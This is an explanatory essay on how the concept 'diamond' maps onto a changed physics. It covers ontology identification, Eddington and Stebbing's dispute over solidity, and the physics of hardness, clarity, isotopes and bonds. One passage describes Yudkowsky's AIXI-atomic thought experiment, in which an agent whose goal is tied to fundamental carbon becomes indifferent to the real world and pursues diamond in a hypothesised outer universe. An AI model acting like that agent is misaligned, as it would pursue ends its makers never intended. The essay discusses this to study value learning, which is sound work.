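# The concept of diamond under a changed physics: which descriptions survive and when the mapping fails

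## What is the puzzle about diamond and a changed physics?

Diamond is a hard, clear, expensive stone made of a lattice of carbon atoms. The puzzle is what happens to the word "diamond" when the physics underneath it changes. Suppose someone defines the word using a picture of matter in which atoms are the basic objects. Carbon is one kind of atom, atoms have no parts, and a diamond is a great many carbon atoms, each joined to four others. Then new experiments lead to a better picture, which has nuclei, electrons and quantum states but no basic object called carbon. Does the old word still pick out anything in the new picture? If so, what, and how could anybody check?

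A world model is the internal description of the world that a person or an AI system uses to predict what will happen. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a world model differs from other machinery inside an AI system because its internal state has to represent a changing world, not only a changing computation. A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Philosophers also use "ontology" to mean the study of what exists, but only the first sense matters here. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, distinguishes the two. The referent of a word is the thing or kind that it picks out. Concept mapping means finding what a concept from an old world model refers to in a new one, if anything.

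The puzzle applies to scientific concepts in general. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask under what conditions such concepts will carry over to the ontology of a new theory, and when translation is possible between human concepts and those of an AI system. They start from the philosopher W. V. Quine's well-known point that two models can make the same testable predictions and have very different internal structures. Knowing that a model predicts well therefore isn't enough to find diamond in it. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that people do manage to match their concepts with each other's. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had narrowed down the possible referents before hearing it. This is decent evidence that concepts often match, though Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is not a guarantee.

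### A goal chosen for its crisp definition

Diamond became a standard example through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who started Arbital, a website explaining AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend). In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) set the problem of specifying a program that would create as much diamond as possible, given a computer larger than physics allows. He wanted a goal that anyone could define exactly. Complexity is an obvious explanation when someone fails to specify human values for a machine, but it can't explain a failure with diamond. In an early draft, preserved in the edit history at LessWrong, a forum that now hosts the page, he compares diamonds with paperclips and prefers diamonds because their definition is easier to state.

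The amount of diamond is defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, meaning that they share electrons. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of its number of neutrons. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, with time measured as in relativity. Yudkowsky leaves finer definitions of "bound" to the reader and accepts any crisp definition, as long as what scores highest under it is something people would intuitively see as diamond.

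That proviso gives a lot away. It makes ordinary judgement about diamond the check on the definition, so the definition can't be the whole of what people mean by the word. (Whether four bonds really do pass the check depends on the chemistry of carbon, which comes later.)

The page's history also shows that a word can keep its referent while the description attached to it is false. The first versions of the definition had "three" where it now has "four". This was corrected after a reader named Malcolm Ocean posted a picture of diamond's structure and asked whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours make graphite, so for a while the official definition of diamond fitted graphite. Nobody concluded that Yudkowsky had been talking about graphite. He and Ocean both meant diamond, which is why "three" counted as a mistake and not as a change of subject. It is harder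 to say how false a description can be before the word loses its referent.

### Two kinds of ignorance

In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, Yudkowsky argues that a precise definition of diamond still leaves two things unknown. The first is the substrate, or what diamond is ultimately made of. Carbon can be defined as having six protons in its nucleus, and protons are made of quarks, but quarks may be made of something more basic. The second is the representation. A programmer might know exactly what diamond is and still not know which numbers in an AI system's model stand for it.

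A companion tutorial, LessWrong's *ontology identification*, describes these two problems as an unknown territory and an unknown map. In its example, a programmer holds graphite, carbon nanotubes and a diamond up to the AI's webcam and notes which parts of the model respond. The AI then reorganises its model to compute faster, and the programmer no longer knows which parts represent diamond. Yudkowsky expects this kind of problem long before any caused by new physics, because a system will find more efficient ways to represent diamond well before it learns anything new about what diamond is.

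For human science, the unknown map is the smaller worry, because physicists wrote their own theories and can read them. But when the list of basic objects no longer includes carbon, reading the list does not settle what "carbon" referred to.

### The agent that could only consider atoms

Yudkowsky's main illustration is an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. It is based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power, which weighs every computable hypothesis about where its sensory data come from and favours the simpler ones. AIXI can't be used to count diamonds because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and no general rule leads from an arbitrary program to the number of diamonds in the world it describes. Yudkowsky therefore restricts the hypotheses to simulated universes of classical atoms, all written in one format. Each atom is a token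 with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Diamond appears as a type-6 token whose list holds exactly four other type-6 tokens, which is easy to count.

The set-up relies on two simplifying assumptions. First, Yudkowsky allows ad hoc rules that reproduce whatever the programmers had observed when they built the agent, because classical atoms can't account even for the glow of hot objects (classical physics predicts unlimited radiation at short wavelengths, the "ultraviolet catastrophe"). Second, he gives the agent a rule for working out what its webcam would show in a simulated universe.

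Suppose evidence for nuclei and quantum mechanics now appears. A chemist would conclude that carbon atoms are six-proton nuclei with electrons around them, and would carry on as before. AIXI-atomic can't conclude this, because none of its hypotheses contain nuclei. The simplest hypothesis it has that fits the data is that an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. On that hypothesis, real diamond exists only in the outer universe that contains the computer, and the diamonds we know are patterns in a calculation. The agent then acts to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe. Yudkowsky admits that it isn't obvious what behaviour would result.

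The tutorial has a variant in which the agent can entertain quantum universes but its counting rule returns zero for them, because it finds no carbon tokens there. The arithmetic shows why this comes to the same thing. Write $P(h)$ for the probability of hypothesis $h$ and $D(h,a)$ for the diamond that the rule counts if $h$ is true and the agent takes action $a$. The agent picks the action with the largest

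$$\sum_h P(h)\,D(h,a).$$

For every quantum hypothesis, $D(h,a)$ is zero whatever the agent does, so those terms cannot favour one action over another. Even if quantum hypotheses hold all but a billionth of the probability, the agent ranks its actions entirely by their effects in the remaining billionth, the universes with basic carbon. This is the sense in which, as Yudkowsky writes, the agent cares only about "ontologically fundamental" carbon, meaning carbon that does not consist of anything further. Our universe contains none, so the agent is indifferent to nearly everything that could happen in it.

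Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives a simpler version of the story. Programmers label examples by the number of four-bonded carbon atoms in them, and hard-code a tool that finds atoms in the system's first world model. When the system moves to a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool finds no atoms, so the system rates all outcomes under its best hypothesis equally. Soares's diagnosis is that the system lacks a method for concept mapping, which means finding "the referents of the labels" in whatever model it currently has.

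One commenter on Arbital thinks the toy example creates the difficulty, because nobody sensible would specify a goal by writing out a model of the world and pointing at a token in it. The commenter argues that whatever process taught the system a word can teach it again under the new physics or, more likely, that beliefs about what the word refers to will shift along with beliefs about physics. This seems right as an objection to hard-coding the token, and it is roughly what happened with chemists, who kept the word "carbon" when they learned about nuclei. But it doesn't answer the question about reference, because beliefs about a referent can adjust well or badly only if something determines what the referent is, and the commenter doesn't say what that would be.

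### De Blanc's definition

Peter de Blanc had already given the general predicament its name. As de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, defines it, an agent faces an ontological crisis when it upgrades or replaces its ontology and its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. His example is a thermostat of sorts. An agent schooled in classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. Give it a quantum ontology and the goal comes loose, since atoms are not clearly defined objects there. They aren't fundamental either, and the new ontology "may contain no reference to atoms whatsoever". (De Blanc goes on to propose a way of translating goals between models, which belongs with the other general procedures.)

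A description can leave out the word "atom" and still cover everything that atoms consist of, so that last remark supports less than it may seem to. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives a similar example, in which someone insists that you are wearing no socks, only threads woven into the shape of socks. A list of the threads would leave out the word "sock", but it would still describe what is keeping your feet warm.

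In some ontological crises, the old concept turns out to refer to nothing. People use the term for human beings too, and the standard example, given in LessWrong's entry on the subject, is a believer who loses faith in God. The former believer concludes that the word "God" never had a referent, whereas a chemist who learns about protons does not conclude this about "carbon". Pärnpuu draws a similar distinction. He treats the step from atomic to sub-atomic theory as a change of granularity, in which the same environment is described in finer detail. He distinguishes this sharply from what he calls warrantless goals, such as the goal of finding his sister when he has no sister. Most people would classify the diamond case as a change of granularity without a second thought. They are probably right, but the classification needs an argument, because the absence of basic carbon from the new model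 is compatible with either verdict.

### Reference and value

De Blanc, Soares and Yudkowsky all write about agents with goals, so they tend to discuss what "diamond" refers to in the new model together with what an agent that valued diamond ought to value next.

*Rescuing the utility function* contains the best reason for separating claims about what exists from claims about what to value. Its example is people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The descriptive claim "Our universe contains no ontologically basic heat" is true, but no experiment establishes that "Only ontologically basic heat can be valuable," which is a claim about what to care about. One person might respond by no longer caring about warmth, and another by caring about the moving particles as he used to care about warmth. Arbital treats both responses as consistent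 and recommends the second. The two people can still agree completely about which bath is hot. Similarly, an agent that wants only partless carbon may be right about where the diamonds are and just not want them.

Carbon-14 is an edge case because it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same kinds of bond. Yudkowsky asks whether a diamond maximizer that had just learned about neutrons would count it as carbon "for purposes of caring about diamonds", and he considers the answer value-laden. That is reasonable for the question of caring. Whether the word "carbon" covers carbon-14 is a separate question, and under his own definition, which allows any number of neutrons, it does. The rest of this report is about reference and treats agents and their goals as background.

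### Five descriptions and a test

Before the physics changed, people relied mostly on folk descriptions of diamond, the things ordinary speakers believe about it. Five are enough here: it is hard, it is clear, it is a lattice of carbon, it is valuable, and it is the thing sold as diamond. The first two report what anyone can see or feel, the third comes from chemistry, and the last two concern buyers and sellers as much as stones. We can ask three questions about each description.

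1. Can someone restate it in the terms of the new model?
2. Is the restated version still true?
3. Does it still tell diamond from other things?

A description of diamond can be restatable in a new model without being true or useful for finding diamond. "Consists of atoms that have no parts" is easy to restate in a model with nuclei and electrons, but it is false. "Has mass" is restatable and true, but it doesn't help find diamond because everything else in the jeweller's shop has mass too. A description that meets all three criteria helps locate the referent.

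The second question, whether the descriptions are still true, seems circular. To check whether diamond is hard in the new model, one seems to need to have found diamond there already, but the descriptions were supposed to be how one finds it. The solution is to take candidates, meaning anything in the new model that might be the referent, and test whether the descriptions hold of each. Samples can supply a first candidate. A change of physics leaves the stones on a jeweller's tray where they were, and the new model has to account for them somehow, so whatever it says they are is worth testing. But letting the samples decide already assumes a theory of reference, and samples can be misidentified. If one of the stones is glass, the samples lead to two materials, and the descriptions are needed to settle which one the word "diamond" referred to.

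## Do "hard" and "clear" survive a description in atoms and electrons?

"Hard" and "clear" seem like easy cases because anyone can check them with a steel file and a sunny window, without any chemistry. But according to an old argument, physics shows that such properties are illusions. If that argument is right, "diamond is hard" is false in the new model, as are "granite is hard" and "the floor is solid", so it can't help anyone find diamond there.

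### Eddington's two tables

The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave the most famous version of this argument in Edinburgh in 1927, in an introduction reprinted in MacTutor's *Arthur Eddington's 1927 Gifford Lectures*. He claims to be sitting at two tables. The familiar table is coloured, fairly permanent and above all substantial. The table of physics is "mostly emptiness", and the electric charges rushing about in it have a combined bulk less than a billionth of the table's (his preface explains that he means the old British billion, a million million). He says that, according to physics, only the second table is really there, and he calls substance "one of the greatest of our illusions".

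A diamond fares no better than the table. Its nuclei take up roughly one part in a hundred million million of its volume.

Eddington concedes, though, that the table described by physics supports his writing paper and that his elbow has only a negligible chance of going through it. He compares the two tables property by property and finds them equivalent for ordinary purposes. That equivalence is nearly all we need to keep calling things "hard". Someone who calls a diamond hard usually means that it scratches glass and that a file won't mark it, and both claims are consistent with Eddington's physics. His physics is inconsistent with the further belief that continuous matter fills the stone without gaps.

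The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937). Her best-known point concerns the meaning of "solid", which people use for what a plank has in common with a block of marble or a cricket ball, and for how these differ from a sponge or the inside of a soap bubble. Anyone who denies that the plank is solid must first understand the word, and Stebbing thought that we can understand it only if it is true of things like planks. *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist*, a study of the dispute, reports two more complaints. Stebbing considered it absurd to ask how the two tables are related, because it makes no sense to speak of two tables. She also thought that scientists who use similes for the public should say where the similes fail, which Eddington had not done when he compared stepping on a plank to stepping on a swarm of flies.

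The swarm-of-flies simile fails for diamond because the nuclei in a crystal vibrate around fixed places, held there by the electrons between them. Flies could hold up a foot only by bumping into it, much as gas molecules hold up a piston, and a swarm of them couldn't scratch glass as diamond does.

Eddington answered Stebbing at a Cambridge philosophy club in November 1938. According to the minutes, he pointed out that scientific books call the scientific chair a chair, and that London's transport board had consulted physicists about improving bus seats. By then he had replaced his two worlds with two "stories", and he held that physics gives us knowledge of structure. This later view leaves little case against "hard", because a description of structure can include how a thing responds when pressed. *Errors of Sir Arthur Eddington*, which defends him against another critic, likewise says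 he would probably not object to calling ordinary matter solid in the customary sense.

Stebbing's reply shows that the absence of solid stuff from the new model is no evidence that stones aren't hard. But her argument fails if it is meant to show that a word must be true of the things people learned it from, because farmers once learned "bewitched" from sick cows that weren't bewitched. "Hard" is safer than "bewitched" because it implies very little about why a thing is hard. We still need measurements to determine which arrangement of nuclei and electrons is the hard one, and whether diamond is harder than sapphire.

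### Scratches and dents

Hardness can be tested by scratching or by denting. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which of them scratches which, and, as Live Science's *In physics first, Chinese scientists create rare 'hexagonal diamond'* notes, diamond is its upper limit. The scale shows the order of the minerals but not how much they differ in hardness. Sapphire is rated 9 and diamond 10, although sapphire dents at roughly a fifth of the pressure.

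The Vickers test measures dents. A machine presses a small pyramid into a polished surface with a known force $F$, and the operator then measures the diagonal $d$ of the dent. The hardness is the force divided by the area of the dent's sloping sides, which comes to

$$H \approx 1.854\,\frac{F}{d^2}.$$

The result is a pressure, usually in gigapascals (GPa). One gigapascal is about ten thousand times the pressure of the atmosphere.

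Diamond has no single Vickers hardness. The Debrief gives a range of 70 to 150 GPa for ordinary diamond. Part of the spread comes from the crystal face, because the bonds meet different faces at different angles. Diamond cutters have long relied on this to polish diamonds with diamond dust, since some of the grains happen to meet the stone with their harder directions. The load also contributes, because the measured value usually falls as the force increases and then levels off. In one composite of diamond and carbon nanotubes, it settled near 90 GPa at forces above 9.8 newtons. The way a crystal grew can matter too. The University of Hong Kong has announced a diamond wafer with a claimed hardness of 200 GPa. The statement "Diamond has a hardness of 100 GPa" is therefore incomplete without a face, a load and some account of the sample.

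This test is also an odd one to use on diamond, because the pyramid that makes the dent is itself a diamond. In the classic field test, which Physics World describes, one presses two materials together and the harder one dents the other. By that rule, a diamond tip could never dent anything harder than diamond. The usual answer is that the tip is mainly under compression while the flat surface beneath it shears, and diamond withstands much more compression than shear. Readings above diamond's own hardness are then possible, but I would not treat them as comparable to the same machine's reading for steel, and neither would most people who know the tip is diamond.

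Plain "hard" easily survives all of this. The American Ceramic Society's *Diamond is hard to beat* gives cubic boron nitride, one of diamond's closest rivals, a hardness of 65 ± 5 GPa at a load of 4.9 newtons. Diamond's range starts at the top of that interval, 70 GPa.

### Why diamond resists a dent and splits under a blow

A carbon atom has four outer electrons, and in diamond it shares one with each of four neighbours. The shared pairs repel each other, so the four bonds point as far apart as they can, towards the corners of a tetrahedron. Each bond is short, about 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), because carbon atoms are small. *Original Ultra-hard Orthorhombic Carbon allotropes C8 with lonsdaleite-type lon topology* (2025) attributes both the density of tetrahedral carbon and its Vickers hardness of 95 GPa or more to these short covalent bonds.

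When something presses on the surface, the bonds at first stretch and bend only slightly, which makes diamond stiff, and they spring back when the load is removed. For a permanent dent, whole rows of atoms have to slide past each other and stay in their new places. In a metal this is fairly easy, because the outer electrons are shared across the whole piece and an atom that has moved one place along is as well bonded as before. In diamond an atom can't slide without breaking its bonds to particular neighbours, and halfway to its new position it has no neighbour at the right angle to bond with. Crystals normally deform through dislocations, which are line-shaped faults that let the rows shift one at a time. At room temperature the dislocations in diamond hardly move, so the pressure can reach around 100 GPa before the surface dents permanently.

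Explaining hardness does not require carbon to be a basic object. In the new model, hardness depends on how steeply the energy of a system of nuclei and electrons rises when the nuclei leave their places. For a small stretch $x$ of one bond, the energy rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, where $k$ is the stiffness of the bond. Zhu (2026), in *Vibrational spectroscopy identifies the bond asymmetry of hexagonal diamond*, calculates $k$ for ordinary diamond as 13.9 electronvolts per square ångström. An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Stretching a bond by a tenth of an ångström therefore takes about 0.07 eV, nearly three times the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature. A full account of hardness must also cover bond breaking, which a dent requires, but this calculation shows how hardness can be restated in terms of nuclei and electrons.

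The same bonds explain why a hard crystal can split under a light tap. Hardness is resistance to a permanent dent, which is a different property from toughness, the resistance to cracking. When a crack starts in a metal, the atoms at its tip slide, which blunts the tip and uses up energy. In diamond they can't slide, so the stress stays concentrated at the tip and breaks one bond after another. The crack also spreads more easily along some planes than others. A split parallel to the faces of an octahedron cuts about 18 bonds per square nanometre, while a split parallel to the faces of a cube cuts about 31. When diamond cutters cleave a stone with a blade and a mallet, they split it parallel to the octahedral faces.

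Pliny the Elder wrote that hammering *adamas*, which was probably diamond, would split the anvil. That is false, so "hard" is true of diamond only if it doesn't include unbreakability. In this narrower sense, "hard" means that a sound piece of the crystal, at ordinary temperatures, takes no permanent dent until the pressure reaches about 70 GPa. As far as anyone knows, this is true of yellow, blue and colourless stones alike, so "hard" survives as a nearly universal truth about diamond.

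Hardness also helps jewellers rule out glass and quartz. It is a disposition, because a stone that nobody has ever touched counts as hard if it would resist being pressed on, whether by a human tool or a grain of sand. Human interests affect the threshold, since people decided how much resistance counts as "hard", and the scale at which the word applies. Yudkowsky's definition counts diamond atom by atom, but a single atom has no hardness, so "hard" can be true only of pieces big enough to press on.

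### "The hardest material"

People often make the stronger claim that diamond is the hardest material there is. This claim compares diamond with every other material, so it can become false, or turn out to have always been false, without any change in our picture of diamond.

According to Physics World, a composite containing wurtzite boron nitride, a hexagonal form of boron nitride, matched diamond's indentation hardness. The other minerals in the composite were much weaker, so researchers suspected that the wurtzite boron nitride was harder than diamond. But when researchers later made it pure, the American Ceramic Society reports, its hardness was only 46 ± 3 GPa, lower than that of even ordinary cubic boron nitride.

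Hexagonal diamond, also called lonsdaleite, is a more serious rival. Each of its carbon atoms has four carbon neighbours, as in ordinary (cubic) diamond, but its stacking pattern repeats every two layers instead of every three. (Whether it counts as diamond is discussed next, under "carbon lattice".) In 2009 a team calculated that it would be 58 percent stronger than diamond under indentation. The crystallographer Natalia Dubrovinskaia said the result would remain unproven until someone isolated the material and tested it, according to Scientific American's *Harder than a diamond* (2009).

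Hexagonal diamond samples of a useful size took sixteen years to make. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct synthesis of millimeter-sized hexagonal diamond from graphite*, measured a hardness of 165 ± 4 GPa on one set of faces, about 50 percent above single-crystal cubic diamond. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *General approach for synthesizing hexagonal diamond by heating post-graphite phases*, measured 155 GPa. In March 2026 a team at Zhengzhou University reported a sample that it described as free of other phases, and this one was only slightly harder than cubic diamond. ScienceBlog's *Sixty Years After Its Discovery in a Meteorite, Scientists Make Hexagonal Diamond* (2026) gives 114 GPa along one direction, against roughly 110 GPa for natural diamond on a comparable surface.

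The load for the 114 GPa figure was 9.8 newtons, according to The Jerusalem Post. The formula then gives a dent with a diagonal of about 12.6 micrometres for the hexagonal sample and, if the load was the same, about 12.9 for natural diamond. The difference is less than the wavelength of visible light. *Hexagonal Diamond Has Been Developed by Chinese Researchers* (2026), an announcement by NSFC, the Chinese science foundation that supported the work, treats the greater hardness as verified. From these figures, I think the hexagonal sample is probably harder, but only slightly. The same team also found a clearer gap in stiffness, a different property, with 1,229 GPa for the hexagonal material against 1,087 for cubic diamond.

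The three hardness results don't fit together well, because an uncertainty of 4 GPa can't explain the 51 GPa gap between two laboratories. Ho-kwang Mao, who led another of the 2025 syntheses, suggests in Scientific American's *Fresh claim of making elusive 'hexagonal' diamond is the strongest yet* that tiny traces of cubic diamond could explain why his group's samples and Zhengzhou's are softer than theory predicts. He may be right, but Yuan and colleagues called their own sample only "nearly pure", and it was by far the harder one. Differences in face, load and grain structure seem at least as likely to be the cause, since they strongly affect hardness measurements of ordinary diamond.

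Even the reason for expecting extra hardness is disputed. The Scientific American report says that the bonds between layers in hexagonal diamond are shorter and stronger than those in cubic diamond. In Zhu's calculations, the bond between layers is instead longer than in cubic diamond (1.561 ångströms compared with 1.541) and about 13 percent less stiff, while the three bonds within a layer are very slightly shorter and stiffer. The two recent X-ray studies of bulk samples can't settle this because they disagree about which kind of bond is longer. Zhu argues that the Zhengzhou sample's vibrations support the calculated structure. If that is right, and if hexagonal diamond is harder, the extra hardness has to come from how its layers are stacked and how they resist sliding.

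So "the hardest material" is not always true of cubic diamond. At best, it is true on some faces at some loads, or if "diamond" includes the hexagonal form. But existing diamonds did not become softer in March 2026, and none of the researchers concluded that the word "diamond" no longer referred to anything, since they used it to name the material that their new one was harder than.

### Why a pure diamond is clear

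Adding electrons to the model helps explain "clear" more than "hard". Nothing in Yudkowsky's universe of atom tokens makes a diamond transparent, so the programmers would have to add transparency as one of their ad hoc rules, whereas it follows from a model that includes electrons.

An electron in a single atom can have only certain energies. When atoms bond, each of these levels splits into a lower one, which holds the atoms together, and a higher one, which pushes them apart. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ atoms, and its levels lie so close together that they form two continuous bands. Carbon's four outer electrons exactly fill the lower band and leave the upper one empty. No electron in the perfect crystal can have an energy between the two bands. This range, called the band gap, is about 5.5 eV wide in diamond.

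Light arrives in packets called photons, and an electron in the full band can absorb a photon only if there is an empty level for it to reach. Visible photons carry between about 1.8 eV (red) and 3.1 eV (violet). Even a violet photon has little more than half the energy that an electron needs to cross the gap, so visible light passes through. To convert the gap into a wavelength, divide Planck's constant times the speed of light by the energy:

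$$\lambda = \frac{hc}{E} \approx \frac{1240\ \text{eV nm}}{5.5\ \text{eV}} \approx 225\ \text{nm}.$$

Violet light has a wavelength of about 400 nanometres, so 225 nanometres is far into the ultraviolet. Diamond is opaque to light with wavelengths shorter than 225 nanometres because that light can lift electrons across the band gap.

Silicon's atoms have the same arrangement as diamond's, but its bonds are longer and weaker, and its gap is only 1.1 eV. Every visible photon has enough energy to lift an electron across that gap, so a slab of silicon is grey and opaque. The arrangement of the atoms therefore isn't enough to make a crystal clear. Even with a wide gap, the light also has to travel straight through the material. Crushed diamond has the same gap as a whole diamond, but the powder looks pale and cloudy because its grains scatter light, as crushed ice does.

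"Clear" means that light we can see gets through, so it describes a disposition of the crystal towards eyes like ours. That disposition rests on the 5.5 eV gap, which would be the same if nobody had eyes, but the limits of what we can see depend on the human retina. Bees see some way into the ultraviolet, but they would still find a pure diamond clear because their vision stops at around 300 nanometres. An animal that saw only at 200 nanometres would find it opaque.

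### Yellow, blue and black diamonds

Many diamonds aren't clear, and the band gap also explains why. Nitrogen has one more outer electron than carbon. When a nitrogen atom replaces a carbon atom, the spare electron occupies a level inside the gap, from which it can reach the upper band with much less than 5.5 eV. Blue and violet photons have enough energy for this but red ones don't, so the stone absorbs the blue end of the light and looks yellow. One nitrogen atom for every hundred thousand carbon atoms is enough to cause this colour. In most natural stones the nitrogen atoms have gathered into groups over geological time. Pairs absorb only ultraviolet light, so a stone can contain a lot of nitrogen and still look colourless. Groups of three around a missing atom absorb some violet light and produce the faint yellow of many jewellers' diamonds.

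Boron has one fewer outer electron than carbon, so a boron atom in diamond adds an empty level about 0.37 eV above the full band. Electrons need very little energy to reach this level, so the absorption is strongest in the infrared. It weakens through the red and is almost absent in the blue, which makes the stone look blue. A few boron atoms per million can produce this color, as in the Hope Diamond.

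Many natural black diamonds contain so many cracks and specks of graphite or other dark minerals that hardly any light gets through. The diamond between the specks may be quite transparent, so one could say that the diamond is clear and only the stone is black. But when laboratories put several boron atoms per thousand into synthetic diamond, the crystal itself can look black, and it conducts electricity much as a metal does.

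"Clear" is therefore not true of all diamond, and it isn't obviously true of typical diamond either. Much of what miners dig up is brown, grey or full of flaws and goes to industry, while most people see stones that somebody picked out for being clear. The belief that diamonds are clear comes from this biased sample. A corrected description survives, that a pure, uncracked diamond crystal lets visible light through. This follows from the new model, which also predicts the exceptions that were oddities under the old description.

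The corrected version still doesn't distinguish diamond well from other materials. Window glass is clear, and so is table salt, which has a wider band gap than diamond but is soft enough for a copper coin to scratch. The 225-nanometre cutoff distinguishes diamond a little better. A very pure diamond transmits ultraviolet light at 250 nanometres and ordinary glass blocks it, so a lamp and a detector could identify the glass stone on the jeweller's tray. But the nitrogen in most natural diamonds also blocks that light, so the test would reject most real diamonds too.

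## Does "carbon lattice" survive nuclear and quantum physics?

"Carbon lattice" singles out diamond far better than "hard" and "clear" do, but it is more vulnerable to changes in physics. Sapphire is also hard and clear, but it contains no carbon. Both "carbon" and "lattice" are needed, because graphite is pure carbon and silicon has diamond's arrangement of atoms. People could tell hard stones from soft ones long before they had a theory of atoms, but the description "a lattice of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others" comes from a theory, and a better theory may have no atoms, bonds or lattices among its basic objects.

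### Carbon

Every carbon nucleus has six protons. Almost 99 percent of carbon atoms on Earth also have six neutrons (carbon-12), about 1 percent have seven (carbon-13), and roughly one in a trillion has eight (carbon-14, which is radioactive). Atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes.

Nineteenth-century chemists recognised an element by its atomic weight and by how it reacted. They didn't have to choose between the two until the 1910s, when researchers found atoms of different weights that reacted in the same way. The chemist Kasimir Fajans wanted to treat these as different elements. Friedrich Paneth and George de Hevesy showed that an electrochemical cell gives the same voltage whichever isotope of a metal it contains, and Paneth argued for keeping one element. In 1923 an international committee sided with Paneth and defined elements by the charge of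 the nucleus, though Fajans's view was also consistent with the facts about atoms.

But the committee's choice had a good basis in physics. Matta (2026), in *The Great Chicken-and-Egg of Chemistry*, starts from the Hamiltonian, the expression for the energy of a collection of nuclei and electrons. In compact form it is

$$\hat H = \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k^2}{2m_k} + \sum_{k<l}\frac{q_k q_l}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 d_{kl}}.$$

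Here $k$ and $l$ run over every nucleus and every electron. The first sum is the energy of motion, which depends on each particle's momentum $p$ and mass $m$. The second is the energy of electrical attraction and repulsion, which depends on the charges $q$ and the distances $d$ between particles. Carbon nuclei are identified only by their charge, which is that of six protons. Replacing carbon-12 with carbon-14 changes only the mass of the nucleus, which appears only in the first sum. Replacing carbon with nitrogen changes the charge, and therefore how strongly that nucleus attracts every electron in the crystal.

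Chemists usually solve for the electrons while holding the nuclei still, which removes the nuclei's kinetic energy, and with it their mass, from the calculation. In that approximation, carbon-12 diamond and carbon-14 diamond have exactly the same bonds. Real diamonds made of different isotopes differ slightly because heavier nuclei vibrate more slowly. Carbon-13 diamond is also about 8 percent denser than ordinary diamond. In 1990 General Electric grew crystals from nearly pure carbon-12, which everyone involved called diamond. They conducted heat about 50 percent better than natural diamond, because natural diamond's mixture of isotopes scatters the vibrations that carry heat.

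### A diamond that turns into nitrogen

When Yudkowsky asked whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14, the case was nearly hypothetical. In December 2024, the University of Bristol's *Scientists and engineers produce world's first carbon-14 diamond battery* (2024) announced a working battery made with the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA). It describes a thin film of carbon-14 diamond, which emits electrons, sealed inside ordinary carbon-12 diamond. UKAEA's *Diamonds are forever?* calls the film the "world's first carbon-14 diamond". Press offices have no special authority over the word "diamond", but this usage follows the 1923 rule.

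The bigger problem with carbon-14 is that it turns into nitrogen. Half of it decays in about 5,700 years. In each decay, a neutron becomes a proton, and the nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino. The nucleus then has seven protons, which makes it nitrogen.

The decay could in principle also knock the atom out of its place. The recoil gives the new nitrogen nucleus at most about 7 eV. *200 keV electron irradiation of single crystal diamond* (Newsom, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a measured value of 30 ± 4 eV for displacing an atom from diamond. The emitted electron carries at most 156,000 eV, and usually much less. The threshold for an electron to do damage is 145,000 ± 15,000 eV, so only the fastest electrons come near it. Nearly every decay therefore leaves a nitrogen atom where the carbon atom was.

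The lattice arrangement survives, at least for a while, as carbon-14 decays into nitrogen. Li, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *14C diamond as energy converting material in betavoltaic battery*, calculated that the lattice of a 64-atom block expands and becomes less stable when one or two of the atoms have become nitrogen. A crystal of pure carbon-14 would reach those proportions after about 130 and 260 years, respectively.

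Yudkowsky's four-bond count falls faster than the carbon content. A site passes only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon. If a fraction $f$ of the atoms are still carbon and the decays are scattered at random, the probability of this is $f^5$. After about 83 years, 1 percent of the atoms are nitrogen and nearly 5 percent of the sites fail. After one half-life, only 1 site in 32 passes, assuming the crystal has held together that long.

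A diamond made of pure carbon-14 would gradually decay into nitrogen, with no specific date on which it stopped being diamond. After 25 years it would contain about 0.3 percent nitrogen, as much as some natural stones that jewellers sell as diamonds. Once it was almost all nitrogen, it would clearly not be diamond. Ordinary carbon also decays, though very slowly, because it contains a little carbon-14. *Diamond Detectors for Direct Detection of Sub-GeV Dark Matter* (2019) gives a rate of about 0.2 decays per second per gram for carbon with the usual share of carbon-14. Carbon from deep underground has about a millionth of that share.

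### Bonded

The Hamiltonian contains no bonds either. Matta explains that they appear at the end of a calculation. A chemist fixes the nuclei in some arrangement $R$, solves for the electrons and obtains an energy $E(R)$, then varies $R$ until reaching a minimum, where any small shift of the nuclei raises the energy. It makes sense to describe a concentration of electrons between two nuclei as a bond only after finding this minimum.

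For a large number of carbon nuclei with six electrons each, $E(R)$ has many minima. One is diamond, and another is graphite, which is slightly lower at ordinary pressure. So even someone who knew the basic equation completely would still have to search among the states it allows to find diamond.

Matta concludes that a bond is a descriptor of the quantum state and can't cause stability, because nobody can change a bond without changing the state it was read from. The same argument would wrongly imply that the temperature of water can't cause scalds, because nobody can change that temperature without changing how the molecules move. Reference doesn't depend on whether bonds cause stability. "Bonded to four others" only has to be true of diamond and set it apart, and Matta agrees that bonds are excellent for classifying things.

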